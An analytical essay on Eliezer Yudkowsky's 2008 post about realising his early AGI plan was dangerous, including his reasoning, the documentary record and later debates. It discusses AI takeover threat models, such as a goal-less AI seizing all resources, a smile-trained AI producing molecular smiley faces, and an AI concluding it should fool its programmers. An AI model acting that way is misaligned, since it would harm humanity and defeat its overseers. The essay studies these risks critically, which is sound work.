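# Yudkowsky's "The Magnitude of His Own Folly": how he came to see his own AGI plans as dangerous

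## What had Yudkowsky planned, and what changed his mind?

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* is a short autobiographical essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) and human reasoning. He posted it on 30 September 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. He writes that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and saw that it would have killed everyone. He had spent most of the intervening years trying to get such a machine built as soon as possible.

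The machine was to be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that humans can do. Yudkowsky expected it to set off an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good coined that phrase in 1965, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Good's idea was that a machine smart enough to improve its own design would then find further improvements, and would quickly become far more intelligent than humans. Other writers called this the Singularity, the term used in the 2008 blog text; the later book edition has "intelligence explosion". "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's own term, both for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity and for the study of how to build one.

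Yudkowsky never attended college. From 2000 he worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He blogged daily on Overcoming Bias from August 2007 to May 2009, then moved the posts to the community site LessWrong. Most of these essays, known as the Sequences, went into the book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. "The Magnitude of His Own Folly" is the tenth of twelve essays in the series "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age", which opens the book's last part, "Becoming Stronger". According to the book's introduction to the series, it serves as a final in-depth illustration of how irrational belief works, using the author's own history as the example.

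That purpose affects how far his account can be trusted. Yudkowsky was writing about errors he wanted readers to avoid, mostly from memory, and he admitted that he couldn't stand to reread his old work. He labels his past selves Eliezer1997, Eliezer2001 and so on, to separate their opinions from his own. But much of his early writing survives on mailing lists and old websites, and it supports some parts of his account better than others.

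### "As fast as possible"

Yudkowsky's plan began with a passage he read in a library copy of *True Names*, by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, about a point in history past which nobody can extrapolate. He recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he first thought Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later, on 18 November 1996, he sent a mailing list a notice titled *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), announcing a web page that offered an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

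He did not think this was reckless, because he believed a superintelligence would be moral. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky writes that when someone asked him early on how he knew this, he took the question as mere denial. He reasoned that he had worked out his own ethics by using his intelligence, and that nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma (a standard puzzle about cooperation) to a chimpanzee. He concluded that greater intelligence should bring greater morality, and that superintelligence would bring what he called "supermorality".

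In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky also argued that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He set 2010 as the target date and preferred 2005. His "seed AI" would start out dumber than a human and make itself smarter by redesigning itself. Since he thought no single team could afford to write it, volunteers would build the core as open-source software and a new commercial industry would supply the rest. If governments tried to regulate AI, he wanted supporters to be ready to oppose or evade the rules, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

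### The argument of 1997

Yudkowsky wanted a proof that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do, not just a hunch that the superintelligence would be moral. He reconstructs his proof in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*.

The argument starts from the premise that nobody knows whether life has any meaning. Let p be the probability that it does, and let V(a) be the value of an action a in that case. If life has no meaning, every action is worth zero. The expected value of a is then p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0, or p × V(a). As long as p is above zero, the action with the higher V also has the higher expected value, so one can always act as if life had a meaning. Humans have argued for some 2,500 years about what that meaning is without settling it, so the problem is probably too hard for them, and they need a superintelligence to solve it.

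The young Yudkowsky had a ready answer to the objection that a superintelligence might exterminate humanity. Either extermination would be the right thing to do, so there was nothing to object to, or nothing was right or wrong, so building the superintelligence wasn't wrong either.

Yudkowsky was right that a possibility in which all options are equally good makes no difference to a choice. But he gave a universe without meaning zero utility because he thought of utility as a substance that outcomes contain, and such a universe had none. As he points out, the argument would work equally well if every outcome were worth 100. In decision theory, utility only represents how an agent ranks outcomes and how strongly. Adding the same constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the agent's choices. A possibility can therefore be ignored only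 if the agent is indifferent between all the outcomes in it. Yudkowsky's conclusion required that nobody has any reason to prefer living to dying if the universe has no built-in purpose, and he had no argument for that.

At least one person told him so at the time. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that "objective meaning" and "no meaning at all" were not the only choices, since a person's own goals are real goals even if they matter to nobody else. Yudkowsky (1999) replied, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, that he had by then separated his design from objective morality. The AI would simply assume that one of its options was the "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he liked. This seems a weak defense, because an option that is correct to the AI, and perhaps to nobody else, is roughly what someone worried about extinction would fear.

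A second mistake underlay the first. Yudkowsky says he thought of "should" as inherently compelling, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He also assumed, without noticing, that whatever compels every possible mind is what human beings mean by "right". If that assumption is false, a superintelligence might search for the meaning of life, reach some conclusion or none, and have no interest in human welfare either way.

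### From argument to design

This teenage philosophy would have been harmless if Yudkowsky had not turned it into a specification. In September 1998, in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*, he announced a long, half-finished document on how to build a seed AI (Yudkowsky, 1998). The design he later calls Eliezer1997's is clearest in messages he wrote a few months after the announcement.

Yudkowsky's clearest account is in *Re: FAQ Additions*, his message to the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1999). The AI starts with no goals. It considers two possibilities, that some goal has a value other than zero and that every goal has a value of zero. If every goal has a value of zero, all choices tie, so that possibility cancels out of the decision. The AI therefore acts as if some goal G is worth pursuing, although it doesn't know what G is. It can then derive subgoals. For instance, thinking about a goal generally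 helps to achieve it, so the AI should think about G. Yudkowsky called this an Interim Goal System. He remembered the cancellation correctly in 2008.

Bostrom suggested giving such machines respect for human rights as a fundamental value, and letting them revise it later if they discovered an objective morality. Yudkowsky said he could live with that, but he would have been a lot happier if the machines had no starting goals. He feared that an AI might go insane from the conflict between goals its programmers had imposed and goals it had reasoned out for itself.

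Two days later, in *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) compared his AI with one that Bostrom might build, whose fixed goal was to maximize joy. Both had precautions such as "Don't harm humans". He argued that a fixed goal might get lost or garbled when the AI redesigned itself, whereas an AI that understood the reasons for its goals could rebuild them. He had therefore thought about how an AI's goals could go wrong, though he expected good reasoning to protect them. This complicates his later statement that he had formed his strategies up to 2000 without considering Friendly AI at all.

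### A precaution added to the same plan

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, and he describes it in *That Tiny Note of Discord* as a very small one. It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. By his own premises this hardly mattered, since respecting anyone's preferences would not be especially right in a meaningless world. But such people would have a motive to oppose his project and support a rival one, and he could not bear the thought of a fight over the Singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, whose money had started the Singularity Institute and who would presumably rather not die, whether or not life had meaning. Yudkowsky didn't want to take his money under false pretenses.

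So he began to work out a fallback morality, which the AI would follow if superintelligences do not get their motives from pure logic. His message of 14 September 2000, *Re: Goals was: Transparency and IP* (Yudkowsky, 2000), confirms both the step and its date. He wrote that, unlike two years earlier, he now believed programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life", and that he would have to write a web page about Friendly AI. Fabulich had made more or less the same point eighteen months earlier. To work out the fallback, Yudkowsky had to think for the first time about how to write a morality into a machine.

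Yudkowsky kept his plan. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he says that in 2001 he treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan for an unlikely event. Having a fallback made him comfortable admitting a 10% chance of error, then 20%, and no shift was large enough to force him to start again. He thinks he should have stopped and rethought everything ("halt, melt, and catch fire"). Instead he rehearsed his old arguments against banning or controlling technology, and the institute still planned to start coding as soon as it had enough money.

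The best check on his memory is *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a long document he published on 15 June 2001. It defined Friendly AI as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AIs advanced enough to make plans in the real world. On strategy, it closely matches what he remembered. He opposed regulation because he expected a legislature to enforce unworkable rules, and he thought "relinquishment", the proposal to give up dangerous technologies altogether, was close to impossible. He also argued that delay would make things worse, because growing computing power would make AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier. He concluded that the best time for Friendly AI was shortly after AI became feasible. He thought the extra work would be small, and expected even a project in a great hurry to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as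 on the rest of the AI.

He used a comparison to defend taking the risk. He wrote that people who find every extinction risk equally unacceptable may prefer a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, with a 5% chance of facing none, to the certainty of facing a 20% risk. The first option carries an overall risk of 85.5%, more than four times as high as the second. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison only helps if somebody knows that the risk of going ahead is nearer 20% than 90%.

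Yudkowsky seems to remember his earlier view of the danger too harshly. In 2008 he recalled that Eliezer2001 recommended Friendliness "just to be sure" and didn't think he knew whether a superintelligence could turn everything within reach into paperclips. Yet in 2001 he had written that most forms of unFriendly AI would mean a sudden extinction, and that the future of humanity was at stake. He discussed an AI that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and converts the Solar System into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. He also proposed a safeguard in which the AI would call for help and stop seeking further growth after 50,000 self-improvements without a programmer watching, and would put itself into stasis at 51,000. By mid-2001, then, he was treating the danger as much more than an unlikely contingency, but it had not changed his schedule.

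In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that Eliezer2001 "did at least" abandon the open-source project, the one thing he remembers giving up, as if he had done so because of his new worry about safety. But a note at the head of *The Plan to Singularity*, last modified in April 2001, suggests that safety had little to do with it. In the note, Yudkowsky attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which might allow a small private team to do the job with fewer resources. He kept the old strategy as a valid fallback.

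### Three examples of one thing

In April 2002 Yudkowsky released a draft book chapter about how minds work (*PAPER: Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*). In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls a reader, Emil Gilliam, remarking that the AI in the chapter looked a lot like a human mind. Yudkowsky answered that a completely alien design would probably be too difficult for human engineers. Looking back, he compares this to supposing that a flying machine needs feathers, a natural assumption for somebody who doesn't understand flight.

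At the time, Yudkowsky was contrasting natural selection with intelligence. Selection had produced human intelligence, but it is blind and has to try everything out in reality, while intelligence can look ahead. His third example of something that steers events came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write and never finished. The story involved an imaginary physical effect that forces a particular outcome to happen. If C must happen, then B, which leads to C, must happen first, and so must A, which leads to B. The effect has no mind and does not evolve, yet it steers events as surely as a planner would.

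He had seen only the differences between the first two examples, but a third made him ask what all three shared. He concluded that each one squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible, and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

The definition upset Yudkowsky's plans, although it sounds bland and many AI researchers already defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. The word "goal" suggests a mind that wants things, which leads people to ask whether an AI would be wise enough to choose better goals, or whether it would realize that its programmers had meant something else. Yudkowsky found that these questions make no sense for the device in his story, which produces whatever outcome it is set to produce and has no mind that could reconsider. He now saw an AI in the same way, as a model that connects possible actions to their results, plus a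 utility function that ranks the results. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer toward a different future. Nothing in the machinery favors the futures that humans call right, so it contained no source of "supermorality".

He then applied this to his own old design and concluded that it would have converted everything it could ever reach into "generic tools", meaning computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He doesn't show how he derived this, but most of the steps are in the 1999 messages. The AI pursues a goal G without knowing what G is. It can still work out what would help with almost any goal, and *Comparative AI disasters* indicates that the system normally favored superintelligence because it was the more useful thing to have. More computers and more energy are useful in the same way. If the AI never works out what G is by pure logic,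 it never starts using what it has gathered and keeps gathering more. People matter to its plans only as material or obstacles. A precaution like "Don't harm humans" would probably not have saved them, because the AI held it as a conclusion open to revision, and the reasons for it would have had to lead back to G.

Yudkowsky adds that the design did this only insofar as it was coherent enough to do anything. Nobody ever built it and, judging by the documents, nobody could have. The conclusion is about the design he had been asking for, assuming somebody had managed to build it.

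The date of the realization is uncertain. In the essay, Yudkowsky puts it in late 2002, after six years in which he had failed to update his beliefs. The LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the "final catastrophic enlightenment" in 2003. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he admits that he isn't sure of the order of events, let alone the year, and that people who were there had already corrected him once.

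The documents narrow down the date somewhat. Gilliam was responding to the April 2002 draft, so the change came later if Yudkowsky has at least that part of the sequence right. By 29 May 2003 he was arguing that an AI trained to produce human happiness, as shown in faces and voices, would fill the world with "tiny little micromachined mannequins"; Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes the message to dispute it. In that argument, Yudkowsky already treats an AI as steering toward whatever its utility function rewards. Late 2002 fits between the two dates, but so does early 2003. A reader of the 2008 post found a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky offered his ideas on enhancing human intelligence to anyone with at least a hundred million dollars a year to spend on them. The reader asked whether he had written it before or after the realization, but the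 message is consistent with either.

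## What does the post argue, and does one man's mistake support it?

The post starts with how Yudkowsky reacted to realizing that his own plans were dangerous. He had once persuaded another would-be AGI builder that Friendly AI mattered, and that nobody could get it just by choosing the right fitness measure for an evolutionary algorithm (a program that breeds solutions by variation and selection). The man lamented that he had almost destroyed the world and called himself a villain. Yudkowsky thought this response would be too proud in his own case, because it would make him feel important when he deserved to be humbled. He also rejected the excuse that he had never come close to destroying anything because he had no code to run, since he had intended to build and run a dangerous AI.

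The excuse was right about the danger. Nobody could have built the 1997 design, and a commenter called PK doubted that Yudkowsky was close to building anything dangerous even in 2008. But the excuse doesn't show that his judgment was sound, because he would presumably have switched on a working version if someone had handed him one in 1998.

### Halt, melt, and catch fire

In the Sequences, "updating" normally means revising a belief in light of new evidence. Yudkowsky now saw that updating also had to change what he did, and that he had to stop. The phrase "halt, melt, and catch fire" builds on an old programmers' joke about an instruction that halts a computer and sets it alight. In practice, it meant saying "I'm not ready" and "I don't know how to do this yet."

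He did not stop as completely as the phrase suggests. He gave up the plan to start coding as soon as the money came in, but he still meant to build an AGI once he knew how to make it safe. The reader who had found the December 2002 message asked whether Yudkowsky had also reconsidered AI as the best route to the Singularity, but got no answer in the thread.

Yudkowsky blames the delay partly on status. He says lay audiences and AGI researchers want to see code, or at least a start-up that will write some when it gets funding. To them, someone who isn't ready to write code looks like any of the six billion other people who can't build an AGI. The field had room for people who claimed to know how to build one and for people who worked on narrow AI (programs for one kind of task) because they didn't know, but it had no category for somebody who was trying to find out. He feared what others would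 say, but he had also absorbed this attitude himself.

Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher involved in a project called OpenCogPrime, objected that the missing category, trying to understand AGI before writing code, was already called "theoretical AI research", and that a fair share of academics did it. He doubted that theory alone would produce the big breakthrough, but he was glad some people pursued it, since they could guide the next steps if a practical project got there first. Yudkowsky asked in reply which theoretical researchers said they were working on AGI. As far as he could tell, the theorists no longer expected to end up coding an AGI, and so were really working on narrow AI.

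This reply saves the point by narrowing it. The point now depends on whether people combined theory with a declared intention to build AGI, not on whether theory was respectable, and Yudkowsky had only his own impression to go on. The thread gave him some support. The first comment was a joke, "Yadda yadda yadda, show us the code", and a later, serious one compared him to a man who plans to write the Great American Novel by thinking about it all his life. (Nick Tarleton, another commenter, said the approach sounds a lot better when you remember that a bad novel could destroy the world.) About two years later a reader remarked that physicists and chemists seem to have no trouble admitting they don't understand something, so the habit may be more common in computing than in research generally. In any case, status explains only why stopping was hard and has no bearing on whether he should have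 stopped.

### "Nature was allowed to kill me"

Yudkowsky says the main obstacle was that he had accepted that failure was possible without feeling that it could happen. He compares himself to a teenager who knows that people die in car crashes but still doesn't wear a seat belt. He always wore his own seat belt, but he thought the future was indestructible. Even after he accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, he assumed that if people survived, the Singularity would come and would be too smart to go wrong. Later he accepted Friendly AI as a consideration, but he still didn't emotionally believe that failure was possible.

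This fits the documents fairly well. In 2001 Yudkowsky was writing about sudden extinction and pressing ahead anyway, as someone might if they believed in a danger without feeling it. But the documents can't show what he felt, and a simpler explanation is that he also thought delay would make things worse, so hurrying made sense to him however vividly he pictured an AI disaster.

Four days after the post, in *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky traced his folly to not believing that the future was vulnerable. He wrote that this was never an explicit belief, but more like a part of him that kept expecting everything to be all right. He had long since stopped believing in God, but some of this optimism remained, so he devised a thought experiment to get rid of it. He compared a universe in which God steps in once things get bad enough with one in which everything follows from physical law,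 and asked which looks more like ours. If ours is the second kind, nothing prevents an outcome from happening just because it is terrible.

He had already argued in the first post that an AI team can follow the rules of science, mean well and be the best team available, and still get everyone killed, because nobody is "being graded on a curve". Commenters debated his closing line, that you could do everything you were supposed to do and Nature could still kill you. Tarleton asked what "supposed to" meant. One reader took it to mean whatever people learn to do to be good scientists or good people. Another, billswift, thought the line was true even of the best possible action, and that people can only improve the odds.

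It matters which of them is right. If only the conventional best falls short, a stricter standard might save everyone. If even the best possible action can fail, that risk is no reason to reject it, since every alternative has worse odds. "Not graded on a curve" describes how outcomes are determined, but people still have to choose by comparing their options, and whether a careful team should go ahead depends partly on what its rivals are doing.

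### The landmine

Yudkowsky then looks back at his old arguments for taking the risk, in which he had claimed to allow for a fundamental mistake and had given reasons for proceeding without full knowledge. He now saw that only his ignorance had let him argue this way, because someone who doesn't know the rules can't work out the consequences of not knowing them. His 2001 comparison of a 20% risk with a 90% risk had this flaw. He met other people who argued the same way, saying they did not know that their idea couldn't work. When he tried to explain how small the target was, they asked how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery.

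So he arrives at his rule: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." He thinks nothing else could have saved him while he was still ignorant. There are many clever arguments for stepping on ground that may hide a landmine, he argues, but they all seem much less clever after the mine explodes.

The argument about ignorance isn't enough by itself. Someone who can't estimate how much harm his ignorance could do can't say whether that harm would be large or small. Yudkowsky also needs a reason to treat what he doesn't know as dangerous.

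He defended such rules more generally three weeks later, in *Ethical Injunctions*. An ethical injunction forbids an action even when it seems to be the right thing to do. For example, you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, because if the murder seems right, it is far more likely that you have made a mistake. One reason for such rules is that humans run on "corrupted hardware", so when somebody decides to rob banks for the greater good, corruption is the more likely explanation. Another is that some actions are "black-swan bets", which may succeed several times and then fail disastrously for reasons the person never considered. Yudkowsky would like an unfinished AI to have a similar rule. If it ever concluded that it should fool its programmers, it would shut down without recalculating, since that conclusion probably indicates a malfunction.

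One objection is that a person who knows these reasons can just include them in the calculation. Yudkowsky answers that reasoning about one's own reasoning can also be corrupt, and that whenever he has seen people revise their ethics, they have made them more lenient.

The landmine rule looks like an injunction of this kind, a flat prohibition that holds however good the argument for breaking it sounds at the time. But Yudkowsky doesn't claim that injunctions are absolute. During the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's atomic program. The watchman had caught them on board and let them continue, and they chose not to warn him. Eighteen people died, yet Yudkowsky can't fault what the saboteurs did. There is also no history of AGI launches to show that such launches are black-swan bets, so he has to rely on theory.

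### Pascal's wager

Some commenters thought the rule would forbid far too much. Alex U wrote that the same reasoning could justify delaying any number of technologies, even the water wheel, because there is always some chance that one leads to our downfall and no way to prove it completely safe. Yudkowsky denied wanting certainty, though he did want a proof. Earlier in the thread, Phil Goetz had compared the argument to Pascal's wager. Pascal held that if Christianity has any chance of being true, however small, the infinite reward outweighs everything else. In what Goetz called the "Yudkowsky wager", the destruction of the universe is so bad that one should work on Friendly AI whatever the probabilities. Goetz granted that this loss is probably finite. He felt Pascal's argument was invalid but had a hard time saying why.

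Tarleton thought the reason was obvious. Pascal has no strong justification for thinking Christianity much more likely than an opposite religion in which only non-Christians are saved. And anyone who accepts such arguments would have to accept any belief with a large enough promised reward or threatened punishment. Tarleton said neither problem applies to Friendly AI. He didn't explain why, but presumably he meant that there are particular reasons to expect a careless AI to do more harm than a careful one, and no equally good reasons to expect the reverse.

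Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, replied to Goetz by comparing AI with asteroids, which could also drive humanity extinct. Scientists can estimate the asteroid risk fairly well, and there are clear ways to spend money on reducing it. If the risk from AI were low enough, one could neglect it and spend the money on asteroids instead. Shulman's point also answers Alex U's later argument, because a large possible loss doesn't justify a precaution by itself when other dangers threaten large losses too. Goetz objected that an asteroid can't turn everything within reach into paperclips and stop interesting life from arising elsewhere. That makes the AI disaster worse, but whether to spend money on preventing it still depends on how probable it is.

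A few years later Tim Freeman complained that Tarleton had not refuted the structure of the wager. He argued that if tiny chances of infinite stakes count at all, a hungry man holding an apple should decide whether to eat it by guessing what Jehovah and Zeus would prefer. Freeman proposed limiting how good or bad an outcome can be. Such a limit would defeat Pascal's argument, but a one-in-ten chance of extinction could still matter.

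Yudkowsky's own answer, in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), was that the flaw in Pascal's wager is its tiny probability, and that people wrongly blame the large payoff. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he adds that people who plan their lives around a 1-in-10,000 chance of a huge payoff are almost certainly doomed in practice, unless they have underestimated the chance. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the threshold for dismissing a risk much lower, at one in a million, because people routinely act to reduce or insure against small risks. Alex U's argument doesn't apply to the water wheel by either standard, since nobody had a reason to give it even a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world, but Yudkowsky needs such a reason for AGI.

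### How small is the target?

The post offers only a phrase, "the smallness of the target in the search space". It means that only a tiny share of possible designs for a powerful AI would leave humanity alive and well, so designers who don't know how to aim will miss. In the comments, Vladimir Nesov compared this to guessing a key of 150 bits. Someone who has found the first 100 bits has about one chance in 10^15 of guessing the rest. Finding ten more bits at the last minute raises that to about one in 10^12, which makes no practical difference. The comparison assumes that a nearly safe AI is as useless as a nearly correct key.

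Yudkowsky had defended the premise in August 2008, in *Magical Categories*. There he criticized a proposal that he and Bill Hibbard had argued about in 2003. Hibbard wanted to train simple machines to recognize human happiness, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Hibbard had replied that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do, and certainly wouldn't be fooled by the tiny molecular smiley faces that Yudkowsky predicted.

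Yudkowsky answers that examples don't determine a concept. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" labels every image yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each new labeled example rules out half of the remaining concepts, but any feasible amount of training still leaves an unimaginable number. Which one the AI adopts depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some generalizations to others.

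He illustrates this with a story that he says may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified a fresh set of their photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network was only detecting the weather. Similarly, pictures of smiles, frowns, cats and boats don't settle whether a molecular smiley face counts as a smile. People reject it at once because they know what they want the AI to do, which the pictures don't show. Pictures of the living and the dead from ancient Greece also couldn't settle whether switching off a patient's life support is murder. Even an AI with exactly the right concept of a human smile might fix people's faces in permanent smiles and start making copies once it was powerful enough.

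All this shows that training examples alone can't guarantee the right goal, which is a serious objection to Hibbard, but it doesn't show that a wrong goal is nearly certain. Every learner faces the same enormous number of possible concepts, and children still learn what a smile is because their inductive bias suits the task. If only a tiny share of possible designs would work, that implies a tiny chance of success only when designers do little better than choose at random. Yudkowsky argues that human values are especially hard to get right because nobody can foresee most of the borderline cases the future will bring, but this argument doesn't yield a probability.

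### What a confession proves

Yudkowsky's own history can't supply the missing premise. No disaster occurred in 2002. He worked out what his old design would have done by applying his new theory of optimization, so his account depends on the theory and can't be evidence for it. It does show that an intelligent person with good intentions can defend a dangerous plan for years, and can even write about the danger without changing the plan. One case can't show how often this happens. In a comment on how capable a reckless AGI researcher could be, Yudkowsky admitted that he was "generalizing from one data point".

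The confession may also count against him. A commenter named Cormac asked how much his "gross past failures" had affected his confidence in his current thinking, and observed that he still wrote like someone who had never admitted one. Yudkowsky thought the tone was just the way he wrote. He replied that anyone can write confidently or doubtfully, so readers should look at what he was doing. He said his failures had drastically changed the standard an AI idea had to meet before he would rely on it. They had kept him from writing code so far and had made him spend much time on better theories of Friendly AI. More recently, they had led him to prepare in case someone else had to take over from him.

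This is a good answer about his conduct, but it doesn't establish how likely his current beliefs are to be true. A high standard for launching an AI protects people from a bad launch, though it isn't evidence that the target is small. A reader who accepts that claim from the post alone is relying on Yudkowsky's word.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. Many trusted his estimates because he had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and had developed many of the first arguments. Garfinkel countered with a series of dramatic predictions from different stages of Yudkowsky's career that had turned out wrong or looked overconfident. For instance, as a young man Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel concluded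 that people should defer to him no more than to anyone else who seems smart and has spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. The nanotechnology example is especially awkward for the 2008 post, because fear of nanotechnology was one of his reasons for hurrying, but the folly he confesses there is his trust in AI.

After a long discussion, Garfinkel listed what he would change. He would either defend his conclusion about deference properly or drop it, since he had done little to weigh the bad predictions against the good work. He would explain that he had used the first examples that came to mind, and had called them cherry-picked because he couldn't show they were representative. He would claim only that nobody in the early or mid-2000s had good enough arguments to be very confident in a fast take-off, in which AI ability rises very quickly. He would also qualify or remove an example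 about coherence arguments, which concern how a rational agent must behave.

Garfinkel stood by the charge that Yudkowsky is biased toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. Some readers had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly high-school essay that anyone might have written. Garfinkel replied that very few people that age start an organization to prevent the disaster they predict, or describe themselves as the only person alive who can stop it. He also found the forecast strikingly similar to what Yudkowsky was now predicting about AI.

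Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thought the post drew far too strong a conclusion. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and most people with cleaner records never made any big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but would correct for that and still give Yudkowsky's general view of the world substantial weight. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without having unusually reliable probabilities. This seems right, and the small-target argument depends on a reliable probability.

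Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that the numbers matter a great deal for decisions. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, a figure he had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, then work to prevent extinction by a pandemic is worth only a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be worth. If the chance is below 50%, the work keeps more than half its value. Ngo replied that it would be better to work out what to do under each person's whole outlook, and then divide resources among the outlooks, than to borrow single numbers from people. Shah agreed that this was reasonable but pointed out that somebody still has to set the shares, and that cutting one from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the total resources.

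## Must Friendly AI work the first time?

Yudkowsky's post implies that Friendly AI has to work at the first attempt, though he never uses the words "first time". He says that a failed launch kills everyone, which leaves nobody to try again. He also mostly takes for granted that an almost Friendly AI is no better than an unfriendly one. In the comments he called the test "Pass-fail" and added that nothing would warn a team that had lowered the requirement slightly.

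Tim Tyler, a commenter, doubted that outcomes divide neatly into winning and losing. He thought they would vary by degree, for instance in how much information about the present world survives or how likely our descendants are to keep some humans around out of historical interest. Another commenter answered that any future with six billion corpses counts as losing, and that most possible minds would readily wipe us out. Tyler replied that most arrangements of a Boeing 747's parts don't fly either, but that this fact is of little use in planning a flight.

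Tyler's reply fairly challenges the small-target argument, but his range of outcomes does little to weaken the claim that Friendly AI must work the first time. That claim depends less on how pleasant a near miss is than on whether anyone can still correct it. A future with a few humans in a museum is better than one with none, but those humans can't fix the AI.

### A definition and a proof

Samantha Atkins, another commenter, asked whether a mere human could ever be 100% certain that an AGI design would not destroy humanity. She had the impression that Yudkowsky would not let himself proceed until he had done something probably impossible.

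Yudkowsky answered that he was not asking for probability 1. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness means at the root of the AI's design, and a mathematical proof, probably computer-assisted, that the AI has this property when it starts. The proof could assume that the chip's transistors work as they should. He also wanted a formal theory of how an AI reasons about changing itself, including the condition it would try to prove before each change. This theory relates to a worry Lara Foster had raised earlier in the thread, that a superintelligence might invent a way to shuffle its own code to produce useful new functions and accidentally do something disastrous, much as a mutation can.

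A commenter called pdf23ds asked how certain Yudkowsky would have to be before pressing the start button, 99.9% or 99.99%. Yudkowsky never gave a figure. He defended the standard partly for its effect on the researcher, writing that anything lower would not be high enough "to cause you to actually think about the problem." Vladimir Nesov had similarly said that provability is about knowing what you are doing at all. He thought it would be very strange to find a design you knew had a 1% chance of working, because somebody who understood the problem well enough to know that would more likely end up with a design they were over 99% sure of.

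Yudkowsky insisted on "precise" rather than "formal", and pdf23ds asked what the difference was. Yudkowsky called a statement precise if it constrains very exactly what to expect, whereas a formal statement might only be one that can be put in neat symbols in a philosophy paper. For example, somebody could write Friendly(x) and add the axiom that if Friendly(x), then x does not harm humans. This is formal, and one can prove theorems from it, but it doesn't help anyone tell which programs are Friendly. Yudkowsky described this as sticking tags on black boxes and putting the tags into a logic. He thought one should first find out what one's black boxes are, then work out how to look inside them. When pdf23ds pointed out that a proof needs a formal statement anyway, Yudkowsky accepted "precise, not just formal" as a fair wording.

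The weak point in the standard is the definition of Friendliness. A proof can show that a program has the property its designers wrote down, but not that they chose the right property. If they had defined Friendliness as producing human smiles, a flawless proof would only guarantee that the program produced smiles. The designers therefore have to get the definition right the first time, without a proof to check it. Yudkowsky's demand for precision makes an error in the definition easier to spot but doesn't rule it out.

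### Stubbed toes

The main objection in the thread came late, from a commenter called homunq, who argued against the idea of a single decisive launch. Yudkowsky's picture of somebody pressing "on" and six billion people dying depends, homunq argued, on a self-contained algorithm that can go from low intelligence to very high intelligence by modifying itself. Homunq thought intelligence was too hard a goal for that, and that it would be much easier to build a series of AIs with IQs of 10, 20, 30 and so on. Developers would need a lot of research just to keep such systems stable up to 100, and along the way they would learn what kinds of mistakes unstable ones make. There would still be a long way to go from an IQ of 100, when AI starts to help with the work, to 500, when humans can no longer follow it. Homunq wrote that "we will stub our toe many times" long before any mistake could be fatal.

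Nick Tarleton replied by asking how confident homunq was that a "hard" (very fast) takeoff would not happen. Another commenter then wondered how soon one might come if humanity spent a trillion dollars a year on AGI, or a hundred billion. Yudkowsky joined in only then, saying that $100 billion a year could slow progress quite a bit, but he did not answer the objection itself.

Tarleton's question is reasonable, because a person who relies on small steps needs to be fairly sure of getting them. But homunq's main point still holds if progress is gradual. The more serious problem with homunq's objection is that it barely distinguishes a stable AI from a safe one. Developers will scrap an AI with an IQ of 80 unless it does roughly what they want, but they may learn little from this about what it would do with an IQ of 500.

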